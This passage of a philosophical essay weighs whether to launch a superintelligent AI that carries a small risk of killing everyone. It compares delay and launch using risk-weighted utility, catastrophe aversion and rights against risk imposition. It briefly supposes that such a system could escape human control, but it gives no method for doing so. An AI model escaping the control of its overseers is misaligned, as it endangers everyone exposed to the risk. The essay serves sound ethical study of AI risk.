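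One reader replied that most of these describe failed pauses, and that a successful one would also stop work on chips and algorithms, for example, and would last until people agreed it was safe to go on. That is fair, but nobody can be sure in advance that a pause will succeed, so Ben can't compare a perfect pause with a realistic launch. Ana also can't count every possible failure against him without saying how likely each one is, and Bostrom does not estimate that either.

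The list is also a stronger objection to some pauses than to others. A worldwide ban could go wrong in nearly all these ways, whereas a leading developer can spend a few months on extra tests without a treaty or police. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But that also makes it short, since the leading companies are only months apart.

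### Objections to Bostrom's argument

The most common complaint about the model is that it leaves out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom is shocked that someone known for stressing humanity's long-term future would omit it, and fears that politicians will take the results literally. Haggstrom adds that the model counts people's well-being but ignores most of what they want, and that few would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in return for living to 1,000.

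Bostrom replies that he does not think only the interests of existing people matter. He wanted to examine one part of ethics at a time, and his earlier work had concentrated on future people. He also observes that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live centuries from now. He writes in the paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

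Including even a small concern for future generations makes a large difference to the results. Another reader reran the simplest timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for those generations. With an initial risk of 20%, and research removing 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. The longer wait would lower the risk at launch from nearly 19% to about 6%, and people could still expect to live another 1,008 years, down from 1,120.

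A related objection is that earlier generations could have used the same argument. Suppose an inventor in 1800 had offered the world a machine with a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 90% chance of killing them all. That averages 140 years each, far more than people could otherwise expect, so by the same formula they should have switched it on. If they had, humanity would probably have died out before anyone now alive was born.

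Someone who cares only about existing people can reply that the machine would not have wronged us, because we would never have existed. Most people will find that hard to accept and will conclude that the survival of humanity matters in itself. Bostrom told the reader who raised the objection that real governments take an even narrower view than his paper, since they care little about foreigners. That may be true, but it does not show that either view is a good guide to whether to risk extinction.

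Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that "now or never" is a false choice, because people who are ill today have other hopes. They say medical research can continue without superintelligence, and AI systems limited to medicine could speed it up. Doctors could also preserve the brains of people who die in the meantime, in case later technology can revive them.

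This objection is good against the simple test but weaker against the timing models, which let people wait. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait. In one scenario, if death rates fell to the level they would reach after success as soon as the system became available, the best pause at a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. He thinks brain preservation may already work, but hardly anyone signs up for it, and progress against ageing has been slow.

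However, the cost of waiting depends on how likely a medical breakthrough is, which he does not estimate. If ordinary medicine gave people the same 20 extra years within a decade, most of Ana's reason to hurry would disappear.

### Is Ben just attached to the way things are?

People often prefer an existing situation just because it exists. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a test for this bias, using the example of a safe technology that makes people more intelligent. Someone who thinks it would be bad to raise intelligence should ask whether it would be good to lower it. If they think both changes would be bad, they need to explain why the present level is the best.

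Ben can try a similar test. Suppose the system already exists and people expect to live another 60 years. Engineers then find a fault that has a 30% chance of killing everyone tomorrow. The only remedy is to switch the system off for good, which would put remaining life expectancy back to 40 years. If Ben would switch it off, he is weighing the risk the same way in both cases. If he would leave it running, he should explain why the same risk is unacceptable when the system does not yet exist. He may have a good explanation, such as that Ana would be creating a danger and the engineers would not.

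Ana should ask herself whether she would leave the system running at a 2% risk, and at what risk she would turn it off. She too may be attached to the way things are, because in 2026 several companies are already trying to build a superintelligence. Anyone who thinks these companies are moving at the right speed should explain why going faster or slower would be worse.

### What kind of default survives

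Ben can fairly ask Ana to wait if the delay is likely to make the system safer or show how dangerous it is, and if that benefit is worth the years people would lose. He does not have to prove his estimate that the risk is 30%. If it has a reasonable chance of being right, and the future of humanity counts for something, a limited delay is usually the less serious mistake. The case for delay is weaker if success would bring enormous benefits and only people now alive count.

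Ana should have to produce the evidence, because she has the system and wants to change what everyone else can expect. But the standard should be one that a safe system could meet. Ben should say beforehand what he hopes the delay will achieve, which results would satisfy him and when he expects them. If he can't name any result that would change his mind, he is asking for a permanent ban, which option value can't justify.

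This kind of default gives Ben a limited time. If the tests go well, Ana no longer has to wait for this reason. If they go badly, the evidence against building is stronger than his original estimate. If they are inconclusive and further work seems unlikely to help, he can't extend the delay just by pointing out that extinction is permanent, because deaths during the delay are permanent too.

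## Whose attitude to risk to use when one gamble covers everyone

Deaths during a delay are as permanent as deaths in a catastrophe. But people who die while Ana waits will die separately, of heart attacks, cancers and car crashes, whereas her system would kill either everyone or no one.

Suppose eight billion people each take a separate 10% risk of death. The number who die will almost certainly be within 100,000 of 800 million. This would be the worst disaster in history, but the survivors could carry on. Now suppose that all eight billion share a single 10% risk. The expected number of deaths, or the average over all possible outcomes, is still 800 million, but there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that everyone does.

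Sharing one risk can be better than taking separate ones. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, give an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of four planes has a fatal fault, but nobody knows which. If they take one plane each, one of them will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, each still has a 25% chance of dying, but there is a 75% chance that they all live, and if they crash, none of them is left to grieve. Schelling thinks they should fly together. But the American president and vice-president travel separately, so that one crash or attack cannot kill them both.

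If grief were all that mattered, extinction would be like the family's crash, because no one would be left to mourn. To show that a shared risk is worse than separate ones, Ben has to say what else would be lost if everyone died together, as the president's security staff can for their own case.

### Fair shares and catastrophes

A train accident at Kaprun killed 155 people, and Austria held two days of national mourning. Road accidents killed 552 people in Austria in 2010, but few would call that a catastrophe. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* discusses several definitions that might explain the difference. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney says that if two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one that could kill more people at once is more catastrophic. By this definition, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death.

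In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Keeney proves that avoiding catastrophes conflicts with sharing risks equally. Suppose two miners have to do a dangerous job. Either one of them takes a 100% risk of death and the other takes none, or each takes a separate 50% risk. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Equal risks seem fairer, but they have a 25% chance of killing both miners, as well as a 25% chance of killing neither. Let *u*(*n*) be the value of an outcome in which *n* people die. Anyone who judges by the number of deaths and prefers equal risks must think that

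¼*u*(0) + ½*u*(1) + ¼*u*(2) > *u*(1),

which simplifies to

½*u*(0) + ½*u*(2) > *u*(1).

They would therefore rather toss a coin between no deaths and two deaths than accept one certain death. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes has the opposite preference.

Fairness does not require people to risk dying together, though Ana might defend her project as fair because everyone faces the same danger. If the miners toss a coin to decide who does the job, each has a 50% risk of dying and exactly one dies. Keeney assumed that individual risks are independent, which limits how far his result applies to real catastrophes, as Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*.

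Researchers have asked people which kind of risk they prefer, with mixed results. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in a note also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, offered people a choice between one certain death in a group and a small separate risk for every member. Most answers showed an aversion to catastrophe. But Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from such studies, and in 13 people accepted the more catastrophic risk. Three showed the opposite, and three were mixed.

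People's choices about risk depend heavily on how the options are worded. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted. Participants could choose 400 certain deaths, or a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. When the question described these options by the number of deaths, 78% took the gamble. When it described them by the number of people saved, 72% took the certain option. Anyone polling the public about Ana's system should therefore describe it both as a 98% chance that everyone lives and as a 2% chance that everyone dies. Even then, these studies are a poor guide to attitudes to extinction, because most of them involved fewer than 1,000 people and all of them left humanity in existence.

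### The last 1% of deaths

The philosopher Derek Parfit gives the best-known reason for treating extinction differently. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people would probably say the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth could remain habitable for at least another billion years. If 1% of people survive, they may rebuild and have a long history ahead of them.

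For example, Ben values humanity's future at 100 years per person, on top of the 40 years that people now alive expect to live. If 99% of them died, the average loss would be 39.6 years per person. If the last 1% died too, that would add only 0.4 years, but the 100 years for humanity's future would also be lost. For Ben, a 10% risk of death that each person faces separately therefore means an average loss of 4 years per person, while a 10% risk that everyone dies together means an average loss of 14.

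Parfit's argument depends on whether the survivors could rebuild and whether their descendants would have good lives. It also depends on the impersonal view. If Ana counts only people now alive, the last 1% of deaths is no worse than any other 1%.

### Small probabilities multiplied by everyone

Even a 2% risk of killing everyone amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Physicists faced a similar problem with much smaller probabilities. Before the Brookhaven laboratory in the United States started a new particle collider, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would consume the Earth in a runaway reaction.

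Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger and pointed out that cosmic rays have caused energetic collisions in space for billions of years, yet the Moon has survived and stars are not turning into strange matter at any noticeable rate. One group calculated that the chance of disaster over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, which it called safe. The other gave several upper limits, depending on its assumptions, and the highest was about 1 in 100,000.

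Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplies these limits by the six billion people then alive. A probability of 2 in 100 million would mean 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 would mean 60,000. In the first version of its paper, the second group considered a weaker limit, about 1 in 10,000, and said it left "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them.

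These numbers are upper limits, so the true danger may have been far smaller or zero. The second group also had theoretical reasons to think that killer strangelets could not form, and considered those reasons sufficient. Kent objects that the limits alone did not show the experiment was safe, although the reviewers had at first presented them that way. Kent argues that, to match existing policy on radiation, the risk of catastrophe should be no higher than about one in a million billion per year, even if we give no weight to future generations.

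People have accepted much higher figures. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who also worked on the bomb, later suggested that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. Kent recommends that people agree on an acceptable limit before anyone proposes a risky experiment, so that scientists do not have to invent one when they already want to go ahead.

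Ana's estimate of 2% is a million times the collider group's main limit. However, her system offers longer lives, while the collider offered knowledge. By her figures, the risk shortens each person's life by an average of 0.8 years, and the chance of success lengthens it by an average of 19.6. A large expected loss can be worth accepting if the expected gain is larger. But Ana can't dismiss the danger just because 2% is a small number.

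### Killing 97% so that 3% can live for centuries

Comparing average gains and losses becomes harder to accept as the risk rises. In Bostrom's main case, where success brings 1,400 years of life, building raises life expectancy unless the risk is above about 97%. One reader objected that the same arithmetic would favour killing 97% of people at random so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. In both cases each person has a 3% chance of 1,400 years, or 42 years on average, compared with the 40 they expect now.

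The mass killing would be monstrous. The reader argues that anyone who cares at all about the future should think the shared risk is even worse, because it would probably end humanity, whereas 240 million people would survive the killing and could have descendants. If so, the shared risk is monstrous too.

Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only when life expectancy goes up, not which risks are acceptable. He added that deliberately killing a random group may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the results are equally good. Some people also object to unequal outcomes, and the killing would leave a few people with enormously long lives and everyone else dead.

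These replies weaken the objection. The killing is monstrous partly because the survivors owe their long lives to other people's deaths, and nobody would benefit in that way from the shared risk. But Ana can't say she is merely letting technology advance, because she would switch on the system herself.

A voluntary version of the case involves the same gamble without killing anyone against their will. Suppose a drug kills 97% of the people who take it and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Very few healthy people with 40 years left would take it, even though it would raise their life expectancy by two years. If another drug killed 2% and gave the rest 20 extra years, many people might take it. So the objection is good against a 97% risk but much weaker against Ana's 2%, at least for people who choose the gamble themselves. The first drug also shows that an average can be a poor guide to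 what people want for themselves, even if future generations do not count.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, uses a theory of rational choice that lets people care more about the worse outcomes of a gamble than an average does. It is called *risk-weighted expected utility*. A person starts with the worst outcome, since they are certain to get at least that. They then add each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on how likely they are to get it. For a gamble with two outcomes,

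value = worst + *r*(*p*) × (best − worst),

where *p* is the chance of the better outcome and *r* is the person's *risk function*. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the value is the ordinary average. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*². A coin toss for £100 is then worth 0.25 × £100 = £25 to them, so they would rather have £45 for certain. A bold person might use the square root of *p*, which makes the same coin toss worth about £71.

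Gambles with more outcomes work in the same way. In Buchak's example, someone whose dull job is worth 4 to them could join a new company. The new job has a 20% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The average is 4.01, just enough to justify moving. A cautious person who uses *p*² starts with the 1 they are sure of, then multiplies each possible gain by the square of its probability. They have an 80% chance of gaining 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2 and a 1% chance of another 1. The new job is therefore worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, so they stay in their old one.

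Unlike the risk-averse people in Bostrom's later models, Buchak's cautious person may value every year equally and still give more weight to bad outcomes.

If Ana builds the system, the worst outcome is no further years of life and the best is 60. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and a risk of *x*, building is better than the 40 years people already expect if

(1 − *x*)² × 60 > 40,

which is true when *x* is below about 18%. With the ordinary average, the limit was 33%, and both Ana's estimate and Ben's were under it. Now they fall on opposite sides. Building is worth 57.6 years at a 2% risk but only 29.4 at 30%. Ben therefore has a reason to object even if he ignores future generations and nobody's rights are at stake. If Ana has the same attitude to risk, evidence about the probability could settle this part of their dispute.

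### How much caution is reasonable?

Buchak thinks that someone who refuses to drive anywhere for fear of an accident may be perfectly consistent but is still unreasonable, because they give too little weight to the good things they miss. There is no exact line between reasonable and unreasonable caution. But according to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024), Buchak has suggested that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is near the limit.

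With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the worse half counts three times as much as the better half. Raising *p* to the power of about 2.6 instead makes it count five times as much. Other functions that do this would give slightly different results. The table shows the highest risk that each attitude would allow, counting only people now alive.

| Risk function | Weight of the worse half, compared with the better half | Limit if success brings 60 years | Limit if success brings 1,400 years |
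|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | The same | 33.3% | 97.1% |
| *p*² | 3 times | 18.4% | 83.1% |
| *p* to the power of 2.6 | 5 times | 14.5% | 74.7% |

Ana's 2% is far below every limit. If she is right about the probability, Ben cannot object merely by saying that people are cautious, much less justify a limit of one in a million that way. Only someone who gave almost all the weight to the worst case would insist on that limit. Ben would need to appeal to the future of humanity or to people's rights instead.

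If they settle on 16%, the plain average of their estimates, people who use *p*² will narrowly favour building, while those near Buchak's limit will oppose it. If they settle on 8.6%, which comes from the geometric mean of their odds, both groups will favour building.

The last column is harder to accept, because it implies that even someone near the limit of reasonable caution would take a 74% risk of death for the chance to live another 1,400 years. Perhaps reasonable people can be more cautious than Buchak suggests, or most of them do not value their thousandth year as much as their next one. Either way, a cautious risk function does not fully answer the objection about killing 97% of people.

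### Choosing a risk for someone else

These limits apply when people decide for themselves, but Ana is deciding for everyone. Buchak imagines that a friend has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. If it were your own shoulder, you could reasonably choose either. If you don't know how your friend feels about risk, Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

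Buchak generalises this into the *Risk Principle*. When you choose for another person, you should use their attitude to risk if you know it. Otherwise, you should assume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be, even if most people are less cautious. Buchak therefore thinks you should choose ice even if you know that most people would risk the heat, when a sizeable minority would not. This differs from buying ice cream for a friend, where you might sensibly choose chocolate because you know that most people like it.

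The reason is that someone who ends up badly off deserves a stronger justification than someone who ends up fairly well off. The chance that the patient had a spasm is a poor excuse for using heat that causes agony, but the chance of a pulled muscle is a good excuse for using ice that does nothing. People who miss a benefit deserve some justification too, so the principle does not require considering only the worst case.

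Under this principle, Ana's enjoyment of risk does not justify building the system. If she doesn't know other people's attitudes to risk, she should use something like the 14.5% limit. Her own estimate of 2% is below that limit, so she could still go ahead as far as attitudes to risk are concerned, but Ben could not, because his estimate is above it.

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma, 2022) surveys views on how to make risky choices for someone else, using the example of a patient who can either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18. The average loss from the gamble is slightly smaller, at 1.8 years, but a reasonable patient might refuse it. Philosophers disagree about what someone else should choose for that patient.

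Some let the decision-maker use any rational attitude to risk, including their own. Luc Bovens, for example, thinks a person may choose more cautiously for others than for themselves, because the decision-maker will feel responsible if things go wrong. But Thoma sees no clear reason to allow extra caution and forbid extra boldness if decision-makers may choose which attitude to use. Ana could then use whatever attitude she liked.

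Others think the decision-maker must defer to the patient's attitude to risk, either because it helps to determine what is good for her or because ignoring it fails to respect her autonomy. Thoma thinks whether deference is required depends on what an attitude to risk is. If a patient values safety for its own sake, a doctor who gambles has deprived her of something, even if the gamble succeeds. If her caution is only a habit in how she pursues other goals, it may deserve no more deference than an arbitrary habit, such as always picking the lettuce on the left.

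A third group would require everyone to use the same attitude to risk when choosing for others, at least when nobody knows what those people want. Buchak thinks that attitude should be cautious, because nobody could reasonably complain of too much caution. Thoma thinks this needs more defence. People who die while Ana waits might well complain that she was too cautious. The philosopher Hecht thinks a decision-maker may sometimes take bold risks for people who have very little, if the gamble gives them a chance of a minimally decent life. Thoma finds no agreement on any of these answers.

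Deference is especially difficult when the risk is shared. A doctor can give heat to a bold patient and ice to a cautious one, but Ana cannot build the system only for people who want it. Suppose half the population is risk-neutral and the other half uses *p*². At a 25% risk, building is worth 45 years to the first half and about 34 to the second. Thoma mentions Scharding's proposal to judge public risks by the average attitude in the population. Averaging the two groups' weights makes building worth 39.4 years, so Ana should not build, although half the population would want her to.

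### Are people more careful with other people's lives?

People seem to be only slightly more cautious when they choose for others than for themselves, so their natural caution does little to reduce the need for a rule. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* quotes a meta-analysis by Pavel Atanasov of 18 studies with 4,784 participants, which found a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. The difference rose to 0.33 when the choice could lead to losses and disappeared when it could lead only to gains. Atanasov suggests that people want to avoid blame for losses more than they want credit for gains.

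A later and larger meta-analysis does not support the overall result. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no general difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others. People's choices varied with the type of decision and whether the options were described as gains or losses. Thoma also cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found that people's choices for others had little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose. So a builder will not necessarily be more careful with the public's lives than with her own, or choose what the public would have chosen.

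### Treating the public as one gambler

Buchak uses the Risk Principle to work out how a society should share benefits, using a method from the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. They imagine people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which member they will be. Harsanyi thinks people would choose the rules with the best average result, while Rawls thinks they would look after the worst-off first. Buchak thinks they should choose cautiously, giving more weight to worse-off people but still some weight to everyone else.

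On Buchak's theory, it makes no difference to people now alive whether they share a risk. If everyone takes a separate 10% risk of death to gain 60 years of life, 90% of them survive. With *p*² as the weighting, the gamble is worth 0.81 × 60 = 48.6 years to each person. A single 10% risk shared by everyone is worth the same. Anyone who thinks the shared risk is worse therefore needs Parfit's reason, or one like it, in addition to this theory.

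Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, shows that Buchak's method can go against what every person wants. In one example, a coin toss affects the welfare of two cautious people, Cat and Dan, who both use *p*². A planner has to choose between two policies.

| | Heads: Cat, Dan | Tails: Cat, Dan | Value to Cat | Value to Dan | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
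| Policy E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32 | 32 | 30 |
| Policy F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

Cat and Dan both prefer policy E. But someone behind the veil does not know whether they are Cat or Dan, or how the coin will land, so they see four equally likely results for each policy. The two worst are 24 and 32 under E, but 24 and 24 under F. The better results under F narrowly outweigh this, so the person behind the veil chooses F. In another of Nebel's examples, choosing from behind the veil leads to a worse distribution of welfare whichever way the coin lands.

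A planner who treated the whole population as one cautious gambler might choose something that none of them wanted. This could happen if Ana's system helped some people much more than others. It does not happen in her simplest case, where everyone has the same prospects and the same attitude to risk.

In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) attacks the assumption that people behind the veil have an equal chance of being anyone. To use this assumption, they would have to know how many people would belong to each social class under every set of rules. Weithman doubts that anyone could know this, and thinks that people choosing a society's most basic rules should not have such information anyway. Nebel's and Weithman's objections both count against extending Buchak's rule from one person to a society, but neither shows that you should put heat on your friend's shoulder.

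### People who may never exist

Buchak has also argued that decisions mainly affecting future people should be very cautious, since nobody can know those people's attitudes to risk. This helps Ben less than it might seem to, because humanity's survival is also a gamble. As the philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out, the future might be terrible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it has a 70% chance of being worth +100 and a 30% chance of being worth −100. The average is +40, so survival is better than extinction, which counts as zero. With *p*², survival is worth −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, which is slightly worse than extinction. Pettigrew takes this result as a reason to distrust this way of setting priorities, not as a reason to bring about extinction.

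Mogensen argues instead that the Risk Principle can protect only people who are certain to exist. Respecting people's attitudes to risk means asking how good a gamble is for each of them. That question has no answer for someone who would not exist under some of the outcomes, because a person who never exists has no level of welfare. Some philosophers avoid the problem by giving non-existence a welfare of zero, but Mogensen finds that as hard to believe as the idea that logic has a temperature. The good of possible people may still matter, but it belongs to a more impersonal part of morality.

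This affects how Ben should do his sums. He values the future at 100 years per person, so with ordinary averages he accepts a risk of up to 12.5%. If he applies *p*² to everything, including the future, his limit drops to 6.5%. If Mogensen is right, he can't defend the lower figure by saying that future people might be cautious. He could apply *p*² to the years of people now alive and use the ordinary average for the future, so that building is better when

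(1 − *x*)² × 60 + (1 − *x*) × 100 > 140.

His limit is then about 9.3%. If he and Ana settled on a risk of 8.6%, just under that limit, he would have to support her. With the 6.5% limit, he would still object.

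## What is owed to people exposed to a risk they did not choose

Suppose Ana and Ben settle on 8.6%, and Ben accepts the higher limit. Ana's neighbour could agree with all their calculations and still complain that nobody asked her.

It is hard to say what Ana owes her, because people endanger one another all the time. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of a man making toast, whose toaster has a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills the woman next door. If she had a right against every risk she had not agreed to, he could not make toast, drive or fly. Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, calls this the "Paralysis Problem".

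If people have a right only against large risks, say those above one in 500,000, then someone could be allowed to fire at a sleeping stranger for fun. Suppose the shooter picks one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, and spins the cylinder. The chance of killing the stranger is one in 600,000, so the rule allows the shot, but Smith thinks no amount of fun could justify it.

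The rule also rewards people for spreading a risk around. If a man tips poison into a pond he shares with one neighbour, she might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmed. If he tips it into a river, each of a million people downstream might have only a one-in-a-million chance, which the rule allows. But the chance that the poison harms at least one of them is nearly two in three.

Giving up the right altogether would be worse. If only the average result mattered, a large enough audience could justify the game with the revolvers, because their small pleasures would outweigh one man's small chance of dying.

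Ana's 2% is 10,000 times the limit of one in 500,000, so she can't call it negligible. Her best argument is that the people she endangers also stand to gain 20 years each, whereas the sleeping stranger gains nothing.

### Paying people for the risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) considers three ways society could treat an action that might violate someone's rights. It could forbid the action, allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone who is harmed, or allow it if that person compensates everyone exposed to the risk.

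Compensation can make up for a dented car, but human extinction would leave nobody to pay it or receive it. For ordinary deaths, Nozick suggests that the law could require a payment to the victim's estate, and that people could sell the right to that payment while they were alive to enjoy the money. This would not work for extinction, because no company would buy a right that it could collect on only after everyone had died.

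Ana could in principle pay everyone in advance. If each person wanted only £1,000 (an invented figure), the bill would be £8 trillion. She would more likely offer the system itself as compensation, since by her figures it gives people far more years of life than it takes away.

Nozick gives reasons not to let people impose a bargain like this. If you learn that a stranger may break your arm and then pay you $500 more than full compensation, you will probably be afraid, even if you think the deal is good overall. Nozick would forbid acts that cause such fear, and a 2% chance of killing everyone would frighten many people. Another reason is that whoever acts first and pays later sets the price. If Ana had to negotiate beforehand, people might demand more tests or a share of the profits.

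Nozick allows some acts without prior consent when reaching the people affected is impossible or very expensive. Ana could point out that nobody can negotiate with eight billion people. But Nozick does not think this difficulty excuses acts with small benefits, and he says that asking whether the benefits are "great enough" is little help unless society has some way to decide. Ana alone can't provide a way for society to decide.

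If society stops Ana from going ahead, it probably owes her nothing. Nozick thinks that a person with epilepsy deserves compensation if the law forbids them to drive, because almost everyone drives and life is hard without it. A factory owner who is forbidden to use an unusually dangerous process deserves none, because he can make a living in other ways. Ana is like the factory owner. But Nozick's principle covers only people whom society forbids to do something, so patients who would have lived longer if she had gone ahead would get nothing under it.

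### If nobody gets hurt

Suppose Ana builds the system and everyone lives. On Thomson's view in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), she has not infringed anyone's claims by taking the risk, though she may still have acted wrongly.

Thomson thinks we have claims against other people that they not harm us, even by accident. In one example, a man comes home and turns on his light as usual. Through a series of freak coincidences, this sends a flash of electricity into the house next door and badly burns his neighbour. The man is not to blame, but he has infringed the neighbour's claim.

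If someone plays Russian roulette on a man who never finds out, and the gun does not fire, the game has not harmed him. Thomson thinks the act is still wrong because it imposes a high risk for no good reason, and she thinks we can explain this without a right not to be put at risk. Such a right would also be hard to define. A log thrown onto a road might cause a bruise, a broken arm or a death, so there is no single harm whose probability we could measure.

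This helps Ana in one way, because a good reason can justify even a high risk. But if the system kills everyone, she will have infringed every living person's claim, however careful she was. Thomson also uses "ought" in a sense that depends on what will actually happen, whether or not anyone knows it. In this sense, Ana ought not to switch on a system that will kill everyone, but this doesn't help her decide beforehand whether to switch it on.

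According to a review in Jotwell, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek objects that moral rules have to guide people who can't know everything, and asks instead what a reasonable person would have found out before acting. How much checking is reasonable depends on what is at stake. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines someone who has checked a revolver and says he knows it is empty, but who may still refuse to let anyone point it at his head and pull the trigger. Similarly, Ana may be sure enough of her system to invest her savings in it, but not to switch it on.

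Another philosopher, David McCarthy, accepts that every risk infringes a right but thinks a good enough reason can justify imposing one. For example, if you suddenly fall ill and have no time to ask, you may take a life-saving drug from someone who has plenty. Smith replies that rights are worth very little if wanting toast can outweigh them. Ana has a much better reason than wanting toast, but her case differs from the drug example because the drug's owner loses only part of a large supply, and Ana has time to ask.

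She cannot rely on her good intentions either. Suppose the man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him toast if he fires one of the 100,000 revolvers at his neighbour. He only wants breakfast and does not wish to endanger his neighbour, but Smith thinks firing the gun for this reason is hardly better than doing it for fun.

Smith's own solution distinguishes how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. A toaster that burns a house down has malfunctioned, but a revolver that fires when the loaded chamber comes up is working normally. Ana may think only a malfunction could make her system kill people, while Ben thinks something much cleverer than people would normally escape their control. If he is right, her project is more like the revolver, even if the probability of deaths is low.

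### What nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks an action is right only if it can be justified to every individual. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains how to apply this to a choice between two policies. We find the person with the strongest complaint against each, and pick the policy whose strongest complaint is weaker. We may not add up different people's complaints, so we should save one woman from death rather than spare any number of people a mild headache.

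On this test, only personal complaints count, so Ben can't appeal to the value of humanity's future in itself. A person's complaint about dying is also no stronger if eight billion others die too.

The strength of a complaint is less clear when the harm is only possible. In an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 will die.

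Scanlon originally judged the choice by its results. Some children will almost certainly die from the second vaccine, and their complaint is stronger than that of a child with a paralysed leg, so we should choose the first. Frick looks at each child's prospects beforehand. Suppose life in full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The second vaccine is then worth 9.99 to every child, and the first only 8. A doctor with one patient would choose the second, and Frick sees no reason to choose differently for a million. The doctor can tell all the parents that the second vaccine was the best choice for their child. Scanlon has since changed his position and credits Frick's work.

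In the simplest version of Ana's case, everyone expects 40 years without the system. With it, everyone expects 58.8 years on Ana's estimate and 42 on Ben's. Frick's test therefore favours building on both estimates, at least if people judge a gamble by its average outcome.

Critics of Frick's approach say that good prospects are no consolation to the children who will foreseeably die. This objection is weak against Ana because her risk is shared, so there is a 98% chance that it kills nobody, while some people are certain to lose 20 years if she waits. But it would be absurd if Ana could make her project easier to justify by ensuring that a failure killed everyone instead of a few people. Anyone who uses this objection therefore also has to count the small chance that everyone has a complaint.

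Rüger has a different objection to Frick. In Rüger's example, a villain puts 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at one box or the other 25. The one box is made of ordinary glass, and the woman inside would die. The other 25 are made of thicker glass, but flying splinters would disfigure the people inside and reduce the value of each life from 10 to 9.5. On Scanlon's theory, you should save the woman.

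Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is in which. Shooting at the ordinary box means an expected harm of 10/26, or about 0.38, for each hostage. Shooting at the other boxes means 0.5 × 25/26, or about 0.48. Frick's approach now lets the villain kill someone to spare the other hostages a much smaller injury. Rüger thinks it can't matter whether you can see into the boxes.

Like the opaque boxes, Ana's system may already be either safe or deadly, with the 2% reflecting only her ignorance. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints for real chance but not for ignorance. On that view, if the system is deadly, people's complaints would have their full strength rather than 2% of it.

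However, this rule would be hard to follow. A patient's genes may already determine whether a drug will harm them, but doctors still have to prescribe it without knowing. Frick's approach is more practical, as long as Ana does not choose to stay ignorant. Frick allows a doctor to skip a test that would identify which children will die, but only if the test costs more than anyone could reasonably expect the doctor to spend. If a year of testing would reveal whether Ana's system is deadly, she can't skip the testing and then tell people that, as far as she knew, their prospects were good.

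### A fair exchange of risks

People expose one another to many risks at once, so it may be better to judge those risks together than one by one. Nozick discusses a suggestion by Charles Fried that people would agree to let everyone impose "normal" risks of death on everyone else. For example, I would accept the risk from your driving in return for being allowed to impose the same risk on you. Nozick thinks this would be unfair to some people, such as a child who is killed by a car before she is old enough to drive.

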